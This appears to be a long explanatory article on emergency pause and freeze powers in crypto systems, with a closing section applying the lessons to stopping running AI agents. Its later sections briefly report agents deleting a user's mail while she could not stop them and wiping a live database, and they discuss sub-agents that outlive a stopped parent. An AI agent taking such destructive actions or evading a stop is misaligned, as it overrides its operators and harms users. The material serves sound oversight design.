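| 1 of 5 | 22.6% | 99.8% |
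| 2 of 5 | 2.3% | 97% |
| 3 of 5 | 0.12% | 84% |
| 4 of 5 | 0.003% | 53% |
| 5 of 5 | 0.00003% | 17% |

Requiring a second signature makes capture ten times less likely and lowers readiness by less than three percentage points, which is a worthwhile tradeoff for a pause. Requiring a fourth lowers readiness by another 31 points, which is too much in an emergency but acceptable for a software change that can wait until the next day.

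However, requiring more signatures to resume than to pause creates a weakness of its own. If two of five keyholders can pause a project and four must agree to resume it, two who turn against the project can stop it and then refuse to sign the restart, leaving the other three one signature short. Requiring only three signatures to resume would solve this, and so would a pause that expires automatically.

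The figures also depend on the keys being independent. Suppose there is a 1% chance that a single event compromises all five, such as a flaw in wallet software that every signer uses. The risk for four of five then rises more than 300-fold, from 0.003% to about 1%, and adding signers who use the same software would not reduce it. Proof of Talk advises checking that keyholders belong to separate organisations and use separate devices. Lewellen, who co-wrote a guide to such groups from the security firm OpenZeppelin, also warns against having too many signers in one jurisdiction.

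### What 705 exploits show about speed and success

The largest study of these powers, by Elem and Talmon (February 2026), covers 705 exploits between 2016 and 2026. Ten were economic collapses, such as that of the exchange FTX, which no pause could have prevented. Another 94 were cases such as phishing, in which there was nothing useful to pause. The other 601 were technical exploits, with losses of $9.6 billion, in which an emergency power could in theory have helped. People used such a power in 130 cases, and Elem and Talmon verified the timing and outcome of 52.

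They sort emergency powers by scope, from a whole network down to one account, and by who can act. A key group is a fixed set of keyholders, often the project's own team. A council also holds keys, but under a mandate that limits its powers and usually requires it to report on their use. The third possibility is a vote or some other decision by the whole community. Real or planned interventions exist for every combination:

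| Scope | Key group | Council | Vote or community decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Network | BNB Chain halts (2022) | Network operators coordinate after the Poly Network theft (2021) | Ethereum changes its rules to undo the DAO theft (2016) |
| Asset | Tether freezes $182 million of its coins (2026) | Gnosis's bridge board blocks outgoing transfers of major tokens (2025) | Yearn approves the destruction of stolen tokens (2025) |
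| Application | Beanstalk shuts down (2022) | Aave's guardians can pause all its markets | Maker's emergency shutdown, now retired |
| Function | Rari stops borrowing of one coin (2022) | Aave's guardians can pause a single market | Maker restricts swaps with the USDC coin (2023) |
| Account | Sonic freezes a thief's account (2025) | StakeWise takes back stolen tokens (2025) | Sui votes to recover frozen funds (2025) |

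In the 52 verified cases, smaller groups acted faster but had lower average success:

| Who acted | Cases | Median time to contain | Average success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Key group | 38 | about 30 minutes | 38.0% |
| Council | 9 | 60 to 90 minutes | 54.4% |
| Vote or community decision | 5 | days to weeks | 87.8% |

Elem and Talmon conclude that councils offer the best compromise for containing a theft, and that votes are better for deciding what happens afterwards. They also compared narrow interventions, on one account or function, with broad ones, on a whole application or network. Narrow interventions had an average success of 43.5% and a median of 25.8%, compared with 40.4% and 10.0% for broad ones. The narrow ones were also slightly faster, at a median of 90 minutes compared with 114. If that holds generally, a project can interrupt fewer harmless users without giving up protection.

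At least half of the broad interventions achieved 10% or less, so even a successful pause often comes after most of the money is gone. For example, the council of the lending system Radiant Capital finished pausing its markets 114 minutes after a theft began in October 2024, but the attacker took about $50 million.

### Weaknesses in the evidence

The 87.8% for votes is the average of only five scores: 100, 100, 100, 73 and 66. A sixth case scoring zero would lower it to 73%. Assigning cases to groups also takes judgement. After a reviewer questioned the result, Elem and Talmon moved two cases out of the voting group because a guardian or the core team had done the stopping.

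Even the remaining cases mix containment with recovery. In May 2025 a thief took $220 million from Cetus, an exchange on the Sui blockchain. Sui's validators, who run the computers that confirm transactions, refused to process transfers from two of the thief's addresses. This froze $162 million, about 73% of the money. The validators then voted, with 90.9% of the voting power in favour, to return the frozen funds. The vote gets a score of 73%, but the freeze had already contained that money. Similarly, Gnosis took about 30 days to approve and carry out a rule change that recovered $9.4 million already held by an earlier freeze.

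A "community decision" could also involve fewer people than a twelve-member council. In the 52 organisations for which Madhwal and colleagues had delegate data, the ten largest delegates typically held about 98% of the delegated votes.

The 16-point gap between key groups and councils could be chance. Scores run from 0 to 100, and if they typically vary by about 40 points, a gap that size between sets of 38 and nine cases would not be unusual. The two also faced different emergencies, and key groups may score lower because they more often respond to thefts that are over within minutes.

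The times understate the total delay because the clock starts at the first credible alert. The 2022 theft from the Ronin bridge went unnoticed for six days. The cases are also the ones with good records, and projects are probably more willing to publish a detailed timeline when their response went well. If someone tried to pause a system, failed and never wrote about it, the case would be among the 471 eligible exploits with no known intervention. A project therefore can't use the study to estimate how much having a guardian would reduce its expected losses. That would require comparing similar projects with and without one.

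A summary of the dataset, *Legitimate Overrides*, is less encouraging than the averages. It counts 137 interventions, seven more than the paper, and reports that people tried to protect 80.6% of the money at risk but recovered only 26.5%. It also treats a rise in the success rate, from 10.9% in 2024 to 82.5% in 2025, as evidence that the industry is becoming more professional. But fewer than 50 incidents caused about 80% of eligible losses, so a few large rescues could produce such a rise without any general improvement.

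The finding about narrow scope has a similar problem. A team can freeze one account only if it knows which account to freeze, so narrow interventions may occur in easier cases. The researchers also did not measure how much harmless activity each intervention interrupted, and used scope as a stand-in.

Their cost model treats disruption as a single shock that does not grow with the length of the pause, which is hard to accept for long pauses. In 2026, trouble with the rsETH token led Lido to stop deposits and withdrawals for 27 days at EarnETH, one of its investment products. Lido's *Kelp Incident Review* reports that Lido paid about 144 ether to cover losses from higher borrowing rates and delayed exits. The pause did not cause all of those losses, but interest builds up daily. The backlog behind a paused AI agent also grows with time.

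### Balancer's expired pause windows

On November 3, 2025, an attacker exploited a rounding error in Balancer, an exchange where users trade against pools of deposited tokens. AMBCrypto's *Balancer recovers $45.7M after $121M hack* puts the theft at $121.1 million, while CertiK's *Balancer Incident Analysis* gives about $130 million because it includes two exchanges that had copied Balancer's code.

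Balancer's team could pause each of the affected pools only for a fixed period after its launch. The limit was a promise to users that they would not have to trust the team forever. By the time of the attack in November 2025, the period had run out for the older v5 pools but not for the newer v6 pools. The monitoring firm Hypernative detected the attack, and its emergency controls triggered within 20 minutes of the first alert, according to Rekt's *Balancer*. A minute later, every v6 pool that Balancer could pause had stopped. The v5 pools stayed open, and ForkLog reports that they suffered most of the damage, while the v6 pools avoided extensive losses.

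This is unusually close to a controlled comparison, because the same attack hit similar pools on the same day. It still doesn't show how much a working pause would have saved in the v5 pools, because they may have held more money than the other pools or lost it sooner. A pause also would not have recovered anything taken in the first 20 minutes. The $45.7 million that Balancer counts as protected or recovered includes money rescued by friendly hackers as well as money protected by emergency pauses.

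An expiry date makes sense if most faults show up early, but the fault in Balancer's code went unnoticed in pools that had run for years. Elem and Talmon suggest ending a pause power only after the code passes a security milestone, such as a mathematical proof that it works correctly or a long period in which paid bug hunters find nothing serious. The milestone would have to be demanding, since Balancer's code had already passed several audits by well-known firms.

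Balancer has since extended the pause capability for new pools, according to The Cryptonomist (2026). It has also added a rule that blocks anyone from effectively borrowing more tokens than will ever exist. No honest user needs to do that, so the rule can apply without an alert or a signature.

### Sonic's incomplete freeze

The same bug affected Beets, a copy of Balancer on the Sonic blockchain, where the attacker took about $3 million in tokens. Sonic's team froze the attacker's account within two hours. *The Notorious Bug Digest #6* (Merhej, Lei and Gingu, 2026) explains that the freeze emptied the account of Sonic's currency and kept it from receiving more. Accounts normally pay a fee in that currency for each transfer, so the stolen tokens seemed to be stuck.

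However, the stolen tokens could also be transferred using a second authorisation method, which let a different account pay the fee. The attacker used it on November 11, eight days after the theft, according to MEXC's *Balancer hackers used the Permit authorization to transfer 195 frozen STS tokens* (2025). Elem and Talmon put the loss at 78.5% of the funds. Dubey reports in *Sonic Recovers 5.8M S Tokens from Hack as Prices Struggle* that Sonic later returned about 5.8 million of its tokens to users with the help of tracing, legal work and freezes at exchanges.

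Merhej and colleagues recommend placing a freeze in the program that records who owns the tokens, because every transfer has to pass through it. Sonic had blocked one way of requesting a transfer but left the program that carried out transfers unchanged. Operators should likewise block an AI agent's action in the service that would perform it. An operator who disabled only the agent's login would repeat Sonic's mistake, because another program could still use access keys the agent had already passed to it.

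Sonic had eight days to look for other routes and close them, but people have little reason to keep looking once a freeze appears to work.

### StakeWise gives up its power

StakeWise, a cryptocurrency staking service, had issued some of the tokens stolen from Balancer and could do more than freeze them. DL News' *Balancer hacker loses $20m after StakeWise uses loophole to take back funds* describes how the seven members of StakeWise's multisig temporarily gave it the power to create and destroy tokens. They destroyed the tokens in the thief's account, created the same number in StakeWise's own accounts and then removed the power. This recovered about $20.7 million for the victims.

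It also revealed that a small committee could take tokens from anyone. A month later, StakeWise's *Renounce osETH & osGNO Token Contract Ownership From the DAO Address* proposed giving up this power permanently, because it made the committee a target for hackers and people who might trick its members. The committee would keep only the ability to reject malicious transactions. The vote closed on December 12, 2025, with every vote in favour, according to DefiLlama. StakeWise planned to delay giving up control of one of the two tokens because an unfinished feature still depended on that control.

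StakeWise gave up a power that had just saved $20.7 million. The decision is reasonable if the power puts far more than that at risk. If all the tokens were worth $1 billion, even a 1% yearly chance of capture would mean an average loss of $10 million a year, and the committee would have to perform a rescue of this size every two years to offset it. Such a committee could instead keep the power behind a timelock, but the delay would have made it useless against a thief who could sell the tokens within hours.

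Today any account can submit a transaction to StakeWise's treasury, and four of the seven members must sign to reject one that voters have not approved (StakeWise's *Treasury*). The threshold for rejecting a transaction, like the one for cancelling a queued change, should be low enough to reach in an emergency when few members are available.

### Maker's retired shutdown

Maker, now called Sky, issues a digital coin meant to stay worth one dollar. It once had an emergency shutdown, a last resort that would have closed the whole system and returned the coin's backing assets to users. Elem and Talmon report that Sky has since retired the mechanism, and that no major project has ever used a full shutdown triggered by a vote during a crisis.

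They attribute its retirement to the risk that someone would trigger it maliciously and to the enormous effort of unwinding every loan and deposit. Both problems arose because the shutdown was so large and final. Unlike a pause, which can be lifted the next morning, an unwarranted shutdown would have ended the business. People might also have hesitated to use it in a real emergency while they were still unsure how serious the fault was.

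### Lido's pause that works once

Lido gave a committee a fast but limited pause power. The first version was GateSeal, a single-use contract that originally let the committee pause withdrawals for six days at any time before May 1, 2024. The paused programs stored their restart time, so they needed no further command to resume. A rogue committee could delay users for six days, but it could not repeat the pause, take money or block the restart.

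The committee has six publicly listed members, and three must sign (Lido's *Emergency Brakes*). Under the same assumptions as the five-key examples, at least three of the six would respond within ten minutes 93% of the time, and an attacker would capture enough keys 0.2% of the time. Lido's *Renew GateSeal for the Withdrawal Queue and Validator Exit Bus Oracle* reports that in a June 2024 drill, the members took just under 25 minutes to gather, decide and trigger a pause on a test network. Lido had proposed the drill beforehand, so it is weaker evidence of how fast they would respond to an unexpected incident at 3 am. Lewellen's guide recommends unannounced tests as well, and suggests a target of 30 minutes from detection to pause.

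A pause that ends automatically has to last long enough for people to agree on a repair, or the system will restart with the fault still in it. Lido's *GateSeal Renewal for 2025-2026* set the length at twice the time a vote takes, plus one day. This gave 11 days, enough to hold a second vote if the first one failed. Decisions took longer once Lido introduced its variable timelock, so the pause now lasts 21 days, which allows ten days for two votes, four for the timelock and seven for analysis and coordination. Slower, more careful decisions therefore gave the committee the power to halt the system for longer.

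GateSeal's limits also left gaps in Lido's protection. If the committee paused two of eight contracts, it used up the whole seal and could not pause the other six. Each seal expired within a year, and voters had to approve a replacement. Four Pillars, a research firm, notes that the 2024 renewal vote finished only five days before the old seal expired. By 2026 Lido had four seals covering more than ten contracts.

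In May 2026, LDO holders voted without opposition to replace the seals with a permanent contract called CircuitBreaker (Lido's *Transition from GateSeals to CircuitBreaker*). The committee can still pause each contract only once before it needs a new vote, but pausing one no longer uses up its power to pause the others. CircuitBreaker also checks whether the target has stopped, and cancels the whole operation if it has not (Lido's *CircuitBreaker*). This check would catch a failed pause command but would not find a second route like the one on Sonic.

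A "heartbeat", a signed message proving that committee members can still act together, replaces the expiry date. If they go a year without sending one, they lose the power to pause and only a vote can restore it. Four Pillars points out that the yearly renewal made all of Lido's voters reconsider who held the power, whereas the committee can treat a heartbeat as a private routine. One message a year is also weak evidence of readiness, since three members could send it in January and lose their keys in February.

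Operators of AI agents could adapt this design for staff on night duty. One person could pause an agent for, say, 12 hours, long enough for the responsible team to arrive and investigate, but could not pause it again without that team's approval. Copying the automatic restart requires the most care. Lido restarts by default because its users need access to their money, but an agent that has been deleting files should stay stopped until someone has found out why.

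## Captured and misused keys

Projects use a multisig so that no single careless or dishonest keyholder can do much harm. This protection fails if an attacker obtains enough genuine signatures, or if the keyholders use their power in ways users never expected. The software may work as designed in both cases, because it can check only whether enough keys have signed.

### Drift, April 1, 2026

Drift was a trading and lending platform on the Solana blockchain. Thieves took control of it with signatures from two of the five members of its Security Council, then withdrew nearly $300 million in about 12 minutes. Drift first estimated the loss at about $280 million, according to Bloomberg's *A $280 Million Crypto Hack Exposes a Human Weak Link in DeFi* (2026). The security firm BlockSec counted $285.3 million in the attacker's withdrawal account, and Drift later put the loss at $295 million in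 its *recovery plan for affected users*.

The thieves had spent about six months gaining the trust of Drift's staff. The law firm Crowell & Moring's *Drift Protocol Exploit* (2026) describes how they posed as a trading firm from fall 2025, met staff at several conferences, joined working sessions and deposited more than $1 million of their own money. Drift blames a group linked to the North Korean state but says the people its staff met in person were not North Korean.

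The theft depended on signatures that didn't expire. A signed Solana transaction normally becomes invalid after about 90 seconds, so someone who tricks a signer has little time to use the signature. Solana also has a feature that keeps a signed transaction valid indefinitely, which helps people who sign offline. BlockSec's *Drift Protocol Incident* (2026) concludes that by March 23, the attacker had used this feature to collect advance approvals from two council members, probably by presenting the transactions as harmless.

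On March 27, Drift replaced most of the council for unrelated reasons, which made the collected signatures useless. By March 30 the attacker had obtained approvals from two members of the new council. BlockSec suggests that the changeover may have helped the attacker, because signers expect administrative requests during one.

The new council could act on two signatures, with no timelock. At about 16:05 UTC on April 1, roughly a minute after Drift made a test withdrawal, the attacker submitted the approved transactions and became the platform's administrator. The attacker then made Drift accept a worthless token as collateral, gave it a falsely high price and borrowed real assets against it.

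Drift had withdrawal limits and circuit breakers that would have restricted the theft, but the administrator could relax them, and the attacker did so before withdrawing anything. A limit gives no protection against a stolen key if that key can remove the limit immediately. A system could instead let the administrator tighten limits at once but require a wait of a day or more to loosen them.

Drift paused the platform at 18:31:47 UTC, almost two and a half hours after the takeover. Safeguards at other companies caught some of the money as it left. Wormhole's Governor held two transfers, and Circle, which issues the USDC coin, froze three. The five transfers were worth about $8.6 million at the prices in Drift's list of stolen assets, or 3% of the loss.

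A timelock would have given Drift a chance to notice and cancel the takeover. The queue would have shown an unknown account about to become administrator, which is much easier to recognise as hostile than the unfamiliar code that confused Beanstalk's founders. Crowell & Moring also recommend requiring a majority of signers, such as three of five. That would have made the attack harder, but perhaps only slightly, since the attacker needed only three days to replace two lost signatures.

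It isn't clear whether the signers misread what they were approving or their computers showed them false information. BlockSec says the attacker manipulated the approval process without stealing any keys. Drift's preliminary investigation found that the fake trading firm may have infected two contributors' devices. More careful reading would help only if the screen showed the transaction accurately. Drift's plans for reopening address both possibilities by requiring signers to use devices reserved for signing and to check each transaction outside the main signing screen (Drift). Drift also plans to put timelocks on critical changes and ban signatures that never expire.

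### Signers who fail together

In several of the largest thefts, one successful attack was enough because the keys were not independent. The signers shared an employer, a screen or a piece of software.

Ronin, a bridge that served the game Axie Infinity, lost its users' money in 2022 because one company had access to too many of its keys. The game's developer, Sky Mavis, ran almost enough of the bridge's validators to approve a withdrawal alone. Another organisation had temporarily let Sky Mavis sign on its behalf, and nobody had revoked the permission. An attacker who broke into Sky Mavis's systems could therefore produce every signature needed for a withdrawal.

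At Radiant Capital in 2024, the signers were different people with their own devices. Crowell & Moring describe how the attackers posed as a known contact and sent a file containing malware. Each signer checked the request, but the infected computers displayed ordinary transactions while their owners signed harmful ones. Investigators link the attack to the same group as the Drift theft.

In 2025, attackers stole nearly $1.5 billion from the exchange Bybit, the largest cryptocurrency theft in history according to *Latest crypto hack sees thieves make off with $280 million* (Garcia, 2026). Bybit's signers all relied on a wallet website run by another company. The attackers altered the website to show a routine transfer while the signers were signing away control of the wallet.

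Safety is therefore better measured by the smallest number of people, companies, programs or devices that an attacker would have to compromise to get enough signatures. The number of signers is a poor measure. In a three-of-five multisig, compromising one company may be enough if three signers work there, and compromising one website may be enough if all five signers read requests on it, even if they have different employers and devices.

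Multichain, another bridge, said its key was divided among several computers. In 2023 its staff disclosed that the chief executive had controlled all of them through a personal account. This dependence on one person made the key easier to misuse and to lose. After Chinese police detained the chief executive, the staff could not properly maintain the service, and when users' money began to leave, they could not stop it.

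People who approve an AI agent's actions can share a weakness in the same way. If two employees both rely on the agent's own summary of a proposed action, one misleading summary can deceive both. At least one of them should see the exact command, displayed by a program that the agent can't alter.

### Acting against one user

Keyholders can also use their own keys against a particular user. In 2025, World Liberty Financial, a cryptocurrency company associated with Donald Trump's family, blacklisted an address belonging to Justin Sun, one of its largest investors. Elem and Talmon valued the blocked tokens at $107 million. The company said it blacklisted addresses to protect users from phishing and suspected misuse. Sun denied wrongdoing and said the transfers in question were small tests.

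Even if its suspicion was sincere, the company acted as both accuser and judge. As the token's issuer, it also stood to gain if Sun couldn't sell, because a large holder's sales can push down the price. Sun had no independent body within the system to appeal to.

At Solend, a lending platform on Solana, the keyholders asked for a vote first. In June 2022, one borrower had a very large loan backed by Solana's own currency. If that currency's price fell further, Solend's software would automatically sell the collateral on the open market. The team feared this would crash the price, overload the blockchain and leave lenders with losses, so it asked voters for emergency power to take over the borrower's account and sell the collateral privately.

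Solend's voters approved the power, but a single participant had cast most of the votes in favour. After widespread criticism, a second vote cancelled it within about a day, before the team had used it. The team faced a real danger, but the borrower had broken no rule. Solend could have limited loan sizes beforehand, which would have treated every borrower alike.

In 2023, the English High Court ordered the keyholders of Oasis, an application for managing cryptocurrency deposits and loans, to recover stolen assets. A thief had taken about $320 million from the Wormhole bridge a year earlier and put some of the proceeds in Oasis. Travers Smith's *DeFi exploits, on-chain interventions, and the private key* recounts that an affiliate of the trading firm Jump Crypto obtained the order, which required Oazo Apps, the company behind Oasis, to use a known weakness in the software to retrieve the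 assets without the thief's key.

The company acted because the court had ordered it to. Travers Smith understands that nobody had designed Oasis to have this power. Users who thought only they could move their deposits were wrong, and so was anyone who had judged the system by its intended controls. The order returned stolen property to a victim, but it also established that a court may compel a company to use any control it turns out to have.

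### Arbitrum freezes 30,766 ether

On April 18, 2026, an attacker used a forged message to take 116,500 tokens, worth about $292 million, from a bridge run by Kelp DAO. The bridge relied on a single verifier to confirm that messages were genuine. The attacker borrowed ether against the tokens, and 30,766 ether, worth about $71 million, reached an address on Arbitrum.

Arbitrum's Security Council responded by using its emergency power to change the network's software, which requires signatures from nine of its twelve members. According to *Security Council Emergency Action* (2026), the council's announcement on Arbitrum's forum, the council added a temporary function to the Inbox, the program through which requests from Ethereum enter Arbitrum. The function could send a transaction as though it came from someone else's address. The council used it to move the ether from the attacker's address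 to one the attacker could not control, then restored the original software. All of this happened in one Ethereum transaction, so no one else had a chance to use the function.

The freeze probably happened at 11:26 pm Eastern Time on April 20, or 3:26 am UTC on April 21. The forum post dates it to 11:26 pm Eastern Time on April 21, but The Block's *Arbitrum freezes $71 million worth of ETH stolen in Kelp DAO exploit* (2026) had already appeared at 12:26 am Eastern Time that day. The post probably combines the Eastern time with the UTC date.

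The council therefore acted more than two days after the theft. One forum commenter argued that a response within hours would show that the arrangement worked, while one that took days would be a reason to reconsider the signature threshold or the monitoring. But the council spent some of that time deliberating, and it was lucky that the ether was still there when it finished. Travers Smith quotes a council member who described "countless hours of debates, technical, practical, ethical and political".

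Arbitrum said in a public explanation, quoted by The Block, that the council had acted with information from law enforcement about the attacker's identity. It said the council had weighed its duty to the security and integrity of the Arbitrum community and had not affected other users. Only a vote by holders of Arbitrum's token, ARB, could release the money.

### Arguments over the freeze

Supporters of the freeze argued that a body able to recover stolen money should do so, especially when the likely thief was working for North Korea. "Decentralization is not a suicide pact," said the investor Haseeb Qureshi (quoted in Capozzalo and Russo, 2026, *Arbitrum Froze $70M of Stolen Funds. Was it Wrong?*). A vote was not a realistic alternative, because a thief can move money in minutes and the exchange Binance later estimated that a full Arbitrum vote of this kind would take about 49 days, including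 the delays.

Critics worried less about this thief than that the council might later face pressure to freeze the money of a dissident or a political opponent. Michael Egorov, founder of the exchange Curve, said a network whose council can freeze anyone is "not neutral infrastructure". The Oasis order makes the general worry about compulsion credible, although that court was helping a theft victim. AI model providers face similar pressure, as Anthropic did when the US government's order led it to withdraw two models worldwide.

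Robby Greenfield, replying to *Security Council Emergency Action*, supported the freeze but pointed out that the council had shown it could do far more than freeze. If it could act as the thief's address, it could also act as other people's. He asked what would stop the council from adding the function again for another purpose. Others asked for published criteria, a report after each use and an explanation of who may request one.

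The requirement for a vote is also weaker than it appears, because the software does not enforce it. Binance's later proposal for releasing other frozen assets uses the same method as the freeze, a temporary change to the Inbox, and nine council members could presumably make that change again without a vote. Their promise to leave the decision to ARB holders deserves some weight, because a breach would be public and would damage confidence in the network.

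Capozzalo and Russo propose settling the argument with rules announced in advance. Some networks would have no council that can intervene, others would openly have one, and users could choose between them. A council would act only on objective triggers, such as published evidence linking money to a sanctioned group. Each freeze would be reversed automatically unless voters approved it within a fixed period.

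Such rules would make a council more predictable, but the last one could return the money to a thief if too few people voted. Dropping it would leave an innocent person's money frozen until voters acted, and Travers Smith warns that investigators may trace stolen assets to the wrong address. One compromise would be to reverse the freeze only if voters reject it or the owner shows an independent reviewer where the money came from.

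Arbitrum is not the only network with such a power. Elem and Talmon cite a survey of 166 blockchain networks, which found that 16 could already freeze funds and another 19 could add this ability with fairly small changes. Users of other networks may not know that their money is subject to the same kind of control.

### Other claims on the frozen money

On April 25, Aave Labs, Kelp DAO and three other organisations proposed using the ether to help cover the losses from the theft. ARB holders supported the plan in a preliminary vote, but a different group of victims then claimed the money.

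Lawyers for people with three unpaid court judgments against North Korea served a restraining notice on "Arbitrum DAO", the network's voting organisation. Gerstein, in *[Constitutional] AIP*, published the notice on the forum. The judgments total about $877 million before interest. The lawyers argued that if North Korean hackers had stolen the ether, North Korea had an interest in it and the creditors could claim it. Unchained reports that the creditors include relatives of a man killed by the North Korean government.

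The attribution to North Korea had helped to justify the freeze, and now it supported a rival claim. Before the freeze, a legal notice would have achieved nothing because only the thief could move the ether. The council's freeze put the ether under the control of people who had to worry about American courts. Bankless' *arbitrum dao approves 70m eth release despite court imposed restraining order* warned that members who moved the money in breach of the notice might face unlimited personal liability.

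Aave's American company asked the court to cancel the notice. On May 8 the judge allowed ARB holders to vote on sending the ether to a wallet controlled by that company, and ruled that taking part would not breach the notice. The restriction would still apply after the transfer, so Aave could hold the ether but not spend it. The judge did not decide who should finally receive it, according to Aave Labs' *[Constitutional] AIP* (2026). The original plan was to send the ether to an account that needed signatures from three of four organisations. The legal solution instead gave custody to one company, which is easier for a court to supervise but concentrates control.

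The council used its power again after thieves attacked Binance on October 29, 2026. It froze about 8,426 ether and 74.6 million ARB, which *Arbitrum’s $30M Recovery Exposes Centralization Risks* (Brooks, 2026) values at about $30 million in total. CoinLab's *Arbitrum DAO vote to give Binance 8,426 ETH, 74.6M ARB hits quorum* (2026) dates the freeze to October 29, while 蕃新聞's *幣安提案Arbitrum DAO 取回遭凍結8,426枚ETH與ARB* (2026) gives 8:08 am on October 30 in Hong Kong. The dates differ only because of time zones, as it was still the evening of October 29 in New York.

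Binance asked ARB holders to vote to return the assets, and offered to cover any legal losses of the council's members, the Arbitrum Foundation and Offchain Labs, which develops Arbitrum. The offer had no upper limit, which suggests that the people involved now take the legal risk seriously. By December 2 the proposal had 160.6 million votes in favour, more than the 150 million needed for a valid vote. Even if it passed when voting closed on December 4, the transfer would have to wait at least another 18 days.

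Elem and Talmon compare such powers with states of emergency, which governments often renew until they become routine. Two freezes in about six months could be the start of that pattern, but both followed very large thefts, and neither is evidence that the council would act in a minor or disputed case.

### What a stolen or misused key can do

A key that can only pause a system limits the harm its holder can do. Drift held about $550 million before thieves robbed it, according to Travers Smith. Suppose they had stolen only a pause key, each pause ended automatically after six days, and each day of waiting cost users 0.1% of their deposits. The thieves could then have caused about $3.3 million of harm before the team replaced the key. They instead captured Drift's general authority and took nearly 90 times as much.

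A thief who steals a pause key can do damage with a badly timed pause but can't directly take the deposits. A key that can move assets, rewrite the rules or disable protections puts everything in the system at risk, so its signers should not share an employer or a signing interface. Its commands should also go through a timelock wherever the project can tolerate the delay.

World Liberty's blacklist doesn't fit neatly into this division. It took no tokens from Sun, but an owner who couldn't sell $107 million of tokens would lose $53.5 million if the price halved during the freeze. A pause that applies to everyone is harder to use against one person, partly because it also restricts the keyholders and their allies. The power to freeze a single account therefore needs an expiry date and an outside appeal, even if the keyholder can't move the money.

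The Arbitrum case also shows that a narrow intervention may depend on a very broad power. The council could target a single account only because it could rewrite the network's software. If it had only been able to pause the whole network, it would have had to halt every user's transactions to stop the thief. A function that could freeze an account but not transfer its contents would have been safer than either power, although users would always be aware that the council could use it against anyone.

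Operators of AI agents can separate these powers more easily, because they usually control the program that runs the agent. The login that pauses an agent should not let its user change the agent's instructions, raise its spending limit or send commands through its accounts. Someone who stole that login could then interrupt the agent's work but could not turn the agent against its operator. The agent itself should have no access to the settings that limit it, since an attacker who took control of it could otherwise remove those limits first, as the thieves did at Drift.

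## What it takes to stop a running AI agent

A pause command works only if it cuts off something the agent depends on. An agent needs a model and a controlling program. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026) uses the term "harness" for the part of that program that carries out the model's requests and "scaffold" for the part that supplies tools and memory. The program in turn needs credentials, outside services that accept them, and a machine to run on. A stop can target any of these, but each option leaves something running.

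### Five places to act

| Where the stop acts | What stops | How fast | What can continue |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model service | New decisions by the model | Seconds, at the program's next request | Commands already running |
| Controlling program | New actions by this agent | Under a second once the command arrives | Sub-agents, scheduled jobs, work on other machines |
| Credentials | Any program's use of the revoked accounts | At once, or when an access token expires | Requests already accepted, accounts nobody has listed |
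| Outside service | The agent's actions at that service | Seconds to days, since another company must act | The agent's actions everywhere else |
| Hardware | Everything on the machine | Seconds for one machine | Copies on other machines, orders already sent |

A provider can cut off the model by refusing the program's requests, and an operator can do the same by cancelling its account with the provider. The program then receives an error instead of the next instruction. A command that is already running, such as one deleting files, continues because it doesn't need the model. Some programs respond to the error by switching to another company's model. If the operator runs a freely downloadable model on its own computers, there is no provider to cut it off.

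Ending the controlling program is usually quicker, provided the operator can reach it. According to the post that Willison reproduced, Summer Yue could not stop the email-deleting OpenClaw agent from her phone, which could send messages to the model but apparently could not end the program. One of the agent's commands carried the comment "Keep looping until we clear everything old". Such a loop repeats without further requests from the model, so it might have kept deleting mail even if the model had obeyed her. Killing the processes would have stopped both the agent and the loop.

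The program can also include its own stop mechanism. In July 2026, OpenAI described a monitor that reviews an agent's whole session and can pause it until the user decides whether to continue. Reviewing the whole session helps detect gradual drift, in which each step looks reasonable but the sequence as a whole is alarming. Perez cites a study in which a simple monitor detected 94.7% of such violations, on average 3.7 steps before they happened.

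Revoking an agent's credentials cuts off its access even if the operator can't find the program. How fast this happens depends on the service. Some services check every access token against a central list, so a revoked token fails at the next request. Others accept a token until it expires. If a one-hour token is issued at 2:00 and the operator revokes it at 2:05, the agent may still have 55 minutes of access. The operator also has to revoke any credentials the agent has found or created for itself.

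The outside service is the last place where anyone can block an action before it takes effect. When a bank freezes an account, no program can use it, including copies of the agent the operator doesn't know about. But the operator has to persuade the bank to act, and the freeze doesn't affect what the agent does at other companies.

Switching off a machine ends everything on it, including processes nobody knew about. It also erases the machine's working memory, which may hold the best evidence of what the agent did. Cutting the network connection first preserves that evidence and stops the agent from reaching anything else. Perez also cites proposals to build off-switches into AI chips. These would suit a large emergency better than one faulty agent, because the chips that run a popular model serve many customers at once.

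### Half-finished actions and queued work

Stopping an agent abruptly can leave an action half done. For example, an agent might issue a refund in two steps, first telling the payment company to send $80 and then marking the order as refunded. If the operator stops it between the steps, the records still show the refund as unpaid, and the agent may pay it again when it resumes. If the steps were reversed, the customer might never be paid. A better solution is to give each refund a unique number and have the payment company ignore a second request with the same number, so that the agent can resume safely wherever it stopped.

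Perez compares this problem to shutting down a chemical plant, where cutting the power mid-reaction can cause the release that the shutdown was meant to prevent. Machinery standards therefore distinguish between cutting power immediately and bringing the machine to a controlled halt first. Programs can offer the same choice. In a controlled stop, the program accepts no new actions, finishes or reverses the current one, saves a record of where it was, and exits. If it hasn't exited after, say, ten seconds, the operator ends it by force.

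Those ten seconds would have been too long at PocketOS, where the agent deleted the live database in nine seconds. An operator needs both kinds of stop and a rule for choosing between them. A controlled stop makes sense when the danger is a broken record, and an immediate stop makes sense when the agent's next action could do more harm than leaving the current one unfinished.

Work the agent has already handed over, such as a scheduled email or an order with a supplier, has to be dealt with separately. The controlling program should log each item as the agent creates it, and record how to cancel it. Without this log, someone has to search every service the agent could use.

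Cancelling is also harder when another organisation has taken on part of the work. Reid and colleagues distinguish systems in which one organisation governs every agent from those in which several organisations' agents interact. An operator that governs every agent can reach them all. If a supplier runs one of the agents, the operator can only ask the supplier to cancel the order, and the supplier's agent may already have passed it to a delivery company.

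### Recursive shutdown and time-limited agents

An agent may start other agents, called sub-agents, and give each one part of a task. On many computers, a process can keep running after the process that started it has ended. Killing the parent agent may therefore leave its sub-agents running with nothing reading their results.

Recursive shutdown stops an agent, the agents it started, the agents those started, and so on. If an agent starts four sub-agents and each of those starts four more, there are 1 + 4 + 16 = 21 agents, and stopping only the first leaves 20 running. Running agents can start new ones while the operator works through the list of agents to stop, so the program should first block new agents from starting, then stop those on the list, and finally check that none are left.

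This method fails if the list is incomplete, but a time limit can still stop the agents missing from it. Each agent gets short-lived credentials, which a separate controller renews while all is well. To stop the agent, the controller stops renewing them. If each renewal lasts *L* minutes, the agent loses its access within *L* minutes, even if nobody can find it and no stop command reaches it. If a sub-agent's credentials can never outlast its parent's, the agent and all its sub-agents lose access within the same period.

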